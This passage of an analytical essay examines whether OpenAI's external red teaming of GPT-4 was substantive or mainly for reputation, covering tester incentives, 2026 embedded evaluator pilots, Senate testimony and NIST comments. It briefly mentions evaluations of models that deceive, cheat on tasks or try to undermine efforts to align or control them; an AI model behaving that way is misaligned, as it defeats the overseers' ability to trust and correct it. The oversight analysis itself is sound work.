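Pay was probably the weakest pressure on GPT-4's testers. At $100 an hour, a tester who worked the full 40 hours earned $4,000, which is unlikely to buy the silence of a professor or a lawyer. Pay also lets a developer recruit people who can't afford to work for free. Professional standards and legal liability help keep auditors honest even though the companies they audit pay them. GPT-4's testers had no comparable standards, but they had less money at stake.

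Selection could do more damage, even unintentionally. A company that picks its own testers favours the risks it already has in mind, and it can leave out its harshest critics without having to refuse anyone. But OpenAI did not pick only admirers, since its testers included Labenz, who complained about the programme, and the people who told *WIRED* about faces.

The prospect of more early access was the strongest pressure on testers, even unpaid ones, and especially on those whose work depended on AI. Labenz took no money from OpenAI, yet he kept his full story to himself for about a year. He gave several reasons, including not wanting to help criminals. He also said that he had experienced "a little bit of tit for tat" from OpenAI and didn't want his company's relationship with it to suffer. OpenAI featured the company on its website, which his team was proud of. He also described early,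 exclusive access as thrilling.

Labenz would have had a conflict of interest under the standard that Anthropic set for its evaluators in October 2026, because his firm was building a product with OpenAI's models. Under that standard, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Labenz was also one of the most persistent critics in the programme, so a conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's conclusions but doesn't show that they are wrong.

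### What evaluators gained in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, both companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices. They had pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators or auditors. The new arrangements give outsiders much stronger rights to see and publish evidence than GPT-4's testers had, but the companies still decide whether to release a model.

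Anthropic gave six people from METR workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company can't veto their conclusions, though it can require the removal of some sensitive information. OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them in more detail.

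| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks on site |
| Subject | Risk assessments, including how far AI is speeding up AI research | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
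| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | The same |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work | Transluce published its working conditions in advance |

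METR has already used its right to publish a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for such risks. GPT-4's testers could not have made this criticism, because OpenAI had published no threshold to compare the model with.

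Formal rights don't fully predict how much the public gets to read. Under older and weaker terms, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted any part of an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. A few weeks later, under the stronger terms, METR's report on AI research at the company was heavily redacted. Anthropic said the aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The evaluators had also seen far more, so there was more to withhold. Readers got a useful table of which evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

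OpenAI's arrangement drew more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also judged that it fell short of the promise. He still welcomed it because OpenAI had picked credible partners without being forced to. OpenAI can also decline to renew the arrangement, since it is voluntary.

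Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028. A developer covered by the law won't be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting anyone, as it could in 2022. But companies now release several models a year, so an annual audit may examine a model only after the public has been using it for months.

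## How the testing was used in public

The last premise of the theater argument is that OpenAI used the exercises to reassure the public and regulators. It did, but a company that has tested a product well is entitled to say so, and the criticism is fair only if OpenAI claimed more than the tests could support. OpenAI's claims about the testing of GPT-4 were mostly careful at the launch and less careful when its chief executive spoke to the US Senate.

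### The launch of GPT-4

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 was fairly modest. The company wrote that it had spent six months adjusting the model with lessons from its adversarial testing programme and from ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2023). It called the results its best ever on factual accuracy and on staying within its rules, "though far from perfect". Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI also urged users to take "great care", and that chief executive Sam Altman tweeted that the model was "still flawed, still limited".

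OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 did not go beyond the system card. OpenAI gave the testers some of the credit without claiming that they had made GPT-4 safe, and it had published figures showing an improvement on GPT-3.5. The technical report ended with a grander claim, that GPT-4 was "a significant step towards broadly useful and safely deployed AI systems", but this is too vague to test.

OpenAI didn't exaggerate the testing in its launch statements, but that is weak evidence of its motives, because modesty can also be good publicity. Fortune noted that Altman had set the bar low before the launch by suggesting that people would be disappointed.

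### What the Senate heard

Altman testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces the statements from the hearing. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported him as saying that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 for more than six months to ensure its reliability, and had used the time to test and improve it with help from external experts. GeekWire summarized him as saying that OpenAI engages external experts "for audits" before it releases any system. Both outlets were paraphrasing, so the comparison here is with their reports of his testimony.

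The length of time was accurate, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. "Delayed" is more doubtful, because it suggests that OpenAI held back a finished product. The company was still fine-tuning the model and developing products with it during those months.

The claim about reliability went too far. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that GPT-4 "is not fully reliable". One of its measures was TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. OpenAI's work on false statements raised accuracy to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. That is a large improvement, but a model that misses four in ten is still unreliable on such questions. OpenAI could fairly say that it had spent the time making GPT-4 more reliable.

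"Audits" was the most misleading word. In the technical report, OpenAI said it was "committed to independent auditing" and had shared some initial steps and ideas, which describes a plan. The testing already done consisted of red teaming without published pass marks and ARC's preliminary test, which METR has since said was not an audit. OpenAI did not need any outsider's approval to sell GPT-4, but a senator who heard "audits" might reasonably think of a financial audit, in which the accountant can refuse to approve the accounts.

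Some of the exaggeration came from the press. Murgia, for example, overstated how fully OpenAI had dealt with Andrew White's chemistry findings. OpenAI isn't responsible for every article about it, but it put its caveats in a long technical document, and most people learned about the testing from shorter accounts.

### The White House commitments and the executive order

Red teaming became part of national policy on 21 July 2023, two months after the hearing, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised that employees and outside experts would test new models before release for dangers such as misuse and help with biological or computer attacks. The document listed public confidence in AI as one reason for red teaming, alongside successful products and national security. The commitment covered only models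 more powerful than those already available, so it didn't apply to GPT-4 or DALL-E 2. It also didn't specify any test result that would stop a release.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. Feffer and colleagues note that the order mentioned red teaming eight times. Under the order's definition, dedicated teams usually do this work, using adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

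The GPT-4 exercise easily fits the order's definition of red teaming. Three employees who spent an afternoon testing a chatbot for profanity would arguably fit it too, as long as they had a plan. The definition did not require outsiders, a threat model, a minimum effort or any response to the findings. Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming was "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes", an idea that people can rally around but that is too vague to write into rules. The order did tell the Commerce Department to develop guidelines, so its drafters knew that a definition was not enough.

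OpenAI can't have designed the GPT-4 exercise to satisfy these policies, because it began recruiting testers almost a year before the commitments. Ahmad and colleagues write that methods developed by companies like OpenAI partly informed the guidelines that NIST was preparing under the order. This let NIST draw on practical experience that few people outside the companies had, but it also meant that the companies could be judged against their own existing practices.

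### What companies and civil society told NIST

NIST asked the public for advice in December 2023, and Feffer and colleagues analysed the comments. Individuals and civil society organisations sent the most. Many of the individuals were angry that companies had trained AI on artists' work without consent, and said little about testing. Small companies often promoted their own products, while larger ones tended to describe their internal tests and recommend rules. Feffer and colleagues sorted the commenters imperfectly, listing the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, as a government agency.

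Companies and civil society groups largely agreed that the order's definition was too vague. Google wrote that people often used "red-teaming" as a catch-all, which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive". The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for global standards. The two sides disagreed more about how much to involve outsiders.

| Organisation | What it told NIST |
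|---|---|
| Google | Require or recommend external red teaming only where it is necessary and technically feasible; most weaknesses need not be made public |
| Intel | Start with AI experts and professional red teamers, and add experts in other subjects as needed |
| Meta | Collect case studies and examples of the best practice |
| OpenAI | Distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole product; ChatGPT needs new tests when its interface changes, even if the model doesn't |
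| Mozilla | Have independent teams do audits and red teaming, and give them tools for it |
| Center for AI Safety | Combine people skilled at jailbreaking with subject experts, and include testers who represent the expected users |

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was one of the GPT-4 testers, so the center had inside knowledge of the exercise. The center's recommendations address two weaknesses of that exercise, the poor prompt-writing that Nathan Labenz complained of and the testers' narrow range of backgrounds.

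Feffer and colleagues accuse many technology companies of deflecting their responsibility for external testing. The accusation is a little harsh on Google, which wanted time to fix weaknesses before anyone published them, as is normal in computer security. But Google didn't explain how to decide when external testing was feasible, so a company could avoid outside testers by declaring that it wasn't.

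Feffer and colleagues conclude from the comments, their case studies and a workshop with experts that the public framing of red teaming "serves more to assuage regulators and other concerned parties" than to offer a concrete solution. The evidence that the framing lacks a concrete solution is stronger than the evidence that it reassures regulators. The comments show that even companies with experience of red teaming wanted clearer guidance, so the term was too loose to work as a rule. But Feffer and colleagues didn't measure what regulators believed, and officials who demand test results and ask the public how to improve the tests don't seem to have been reassured very much.

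Officials may have adopted red teaming simply because it was popular. Feffer and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI developers should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Such broad agreement is easier to get when each person can interpret "red teaming" differently.

### Public trust as a stated benefit

OpenAI has been open about wanting red teaming to help its credibility. Ahmad and colleagues list "enhancing public trust and the legitimacy of AI risk assessments" among the benefits, alongside finding new risks and testing safeguards. They argue that independent experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

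OpenAI's public use of the testing is weak evidence that it was only a reputational exercise, because anyone who pays for a test wants people to believe the result. A restaurant displays its hygiene rating to attract customers, and the inspection can still be thorough. But the inspector can give a dirty kitchen a bad rating, and the restaurant can't change it. OpenAI chose its testers and wrote the public account of what they found. Ahmad and colleagues concede that testers often have outside interests and that early access may give them an unfair advantage in research or business, which makes it harder to present external testers as a cure for conflicts of interest.

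OpenAI consulted its critics. It thanked Heidy Khlaaf for comments on drafts of the GPT-4 system card and cited her paper in the footnote about "false assurances". Lama Ahmad, who led the expert red teaming of GPT-4, spoke at the workshop that Feffer and colleagues organised. In a 2024 paper, she and colleagues at OpenAI cited the Feffer study when they warned that red teaming is "not a panacea", and thanked Feffer for advice.

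### Would a company staging a show publish its failures?

OpenAI published a good deal that was unflattering to itself, and defenders can build an argument on this:

1. Publishing failures is costly because it helps critics, rivals and attackers.
2. A company that tested its model only for show would avoid that cost.
3. OpenAI published a jailbreak that still worked at launch, harmful answers from the final model and the likely biases of its testers.
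4. Therefore OpenAI was probably not testing only for show.

The argument is stronger if a company running a reputational exercise would be unlikely to publish the same things. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking that a serious effort and a reputational exercise are equally likely. If 80% of serious companies would publish such a document and only 20% of the others would, the reader should now be 80% confident that the effort was serious (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2)). If 60% of the others would publish it, because the admissions would do them little harm, the reader should be only about 57% confident (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)).

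Some of the admissions probably harmed OpenAI. Murgia reports that a technology ethics group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission after the launch, calling GPT-4 "biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety". Such a complaint is easier to write when the company has published examples of its own model's biases.

Other admissions carried little risk for OpenAI. It picked the examples by hand, and in its main display of harmful content, GPT-4-early gives a bad answer to all seven prompts while GPT-4-launch refuses six. Customers could not use GPT-4-early, so its failures did little harm to sales and made the released model look better. When OpenAI warned the public that GPT-4 can rival human propagandists, it also told potential customers that the model writes persuasively.

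OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. It also disclosed only some details of the testing, leaving out the hours and the cost, which Feffer and colleagues think every report on a red-teaming exercise should include.

OpenAI's general admissions are the hardest to explain as publicity. It wrote that its recruiting had probably biased the testing, that its safeguards were brittle and that it had not tested them robustly in other languages. Each admission lowers the value of every favourable result in the card, and few readers would have noticed if OpenAI had left them out. They are better evidence of good faith than any single bad answer, and they make it hard to believe that the whole exercise was only publicity.

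Even if OpenAI chose its examples in good faith, readers depend on its selection and can't use the examples to estimate what share of the reported hazards remained in the released model. The company could have made such an estimate possible by publishing a random sample of its testers' reports, with dangerous details removed. If 10 of 50 sampled reports described hazards that remained, readers could estimate that about 20% of all reported hazards did, give or take 11 percentage points.

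OpenAI did cite outside testing to reassure people, so the fourth premise is true in its basic form. The stronger charge, that OpenAI misled people about what the testing had established, fits the reported Senate testimony much better than it fits the system card.

### What taking part implied

OpenAI named 41 of its outside testers in the acknowledgements of both the technical report and the system card. A list like this can make it seem that the people on it endorse the product. OpenAI guarded against that by stating that participation "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies".

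The disclaimer was fair to the testers, some of whom had serious reservations. It covers the company's plans and policies, but not whether the testers thought the testing was adequate. A tester's opinion of the release could differ from their opinion of the tests. Labenz, who is on the list, supported the launch but complained about how OpenAI ran the programme. The disclaimer also came near the end of both documents, where someone who had only heard that "external experts" tested GPT-4 would not see it.

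### The testers' divided verdicts

Many of the testers told Murgia that OpenAI had done a rigorous safety assessment before the launch. This is an important point in OpenAI's favour, because the testers had seen more than almost any other outsider and could have criticised the company. But Murgia doesn't say how many said this, and interviewed only a minority of the red team. Each tester also knew mainly one subject. Maarten Sap, for example, was well placed to judge OpenAI's work on toxic language, but not whether it had done enough about nuclear weapons.

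Several of those interviewed wanted more to be done. Hendrycks called for "much more robust safety evaluations" before AI systems could act on the internet, and worried about a chatbot that could open someone's bank account or send the police to their house. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies AI evaluation in Valencia, also thought internet access could make the system far more powerful. Sara Kingsley, a labour economist, wanted developers to display the known harms "like a nutrition label", and said the work is never finished.

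These testers' views may be compatible with those of the testers who praised OpenAI. A company can test a chatbot thoroughly and still know little about what will happen when other companies connect it to bank accounts and booking systems. OpenAI launched plug-ins that allowed such connections within weeks of GPT-4, so the testers' praise for the chatbot was already out of date as an assessment of the product.

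Aviv Ovadya, who studies technology's effects on democracy, thought red teaming was valuable but far from sufficient. He explained in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that red teams traditionally look for ways to break a system so that its owners can protect it. GPT-4 could also damage things that OpenAI doesn't own, such as public trust. A scammer may use the model as intended, to write a polite and convincing letter, and training it to refuse obvious requests for scams will not stop this.

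Ovadya proposed using the same model to build defences, such as a tool that recognises fraud. He called this "violet teaming" because it combines the red team, which attacks, with the blue team, which defends. He wanted as much of this as possible to happen before release. He saw little economic incentive for companies to slow down, so he thought the defences would have to be built quickly.

Ovadya was also dissatisfied with who made the decisions. He suggested bringing together a representative sample of the people AI would affect and letting them decide its limits. He thought it was not enough to give everyone access to the technology or to rely on companies to be responsible. Meta had run small trials of such assemblies in five countries, on what Facebook should do about climate misinformation. Ovadya had won support for a similar trial at Twitter, but the company then laid off nearly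 everyone he was working with.
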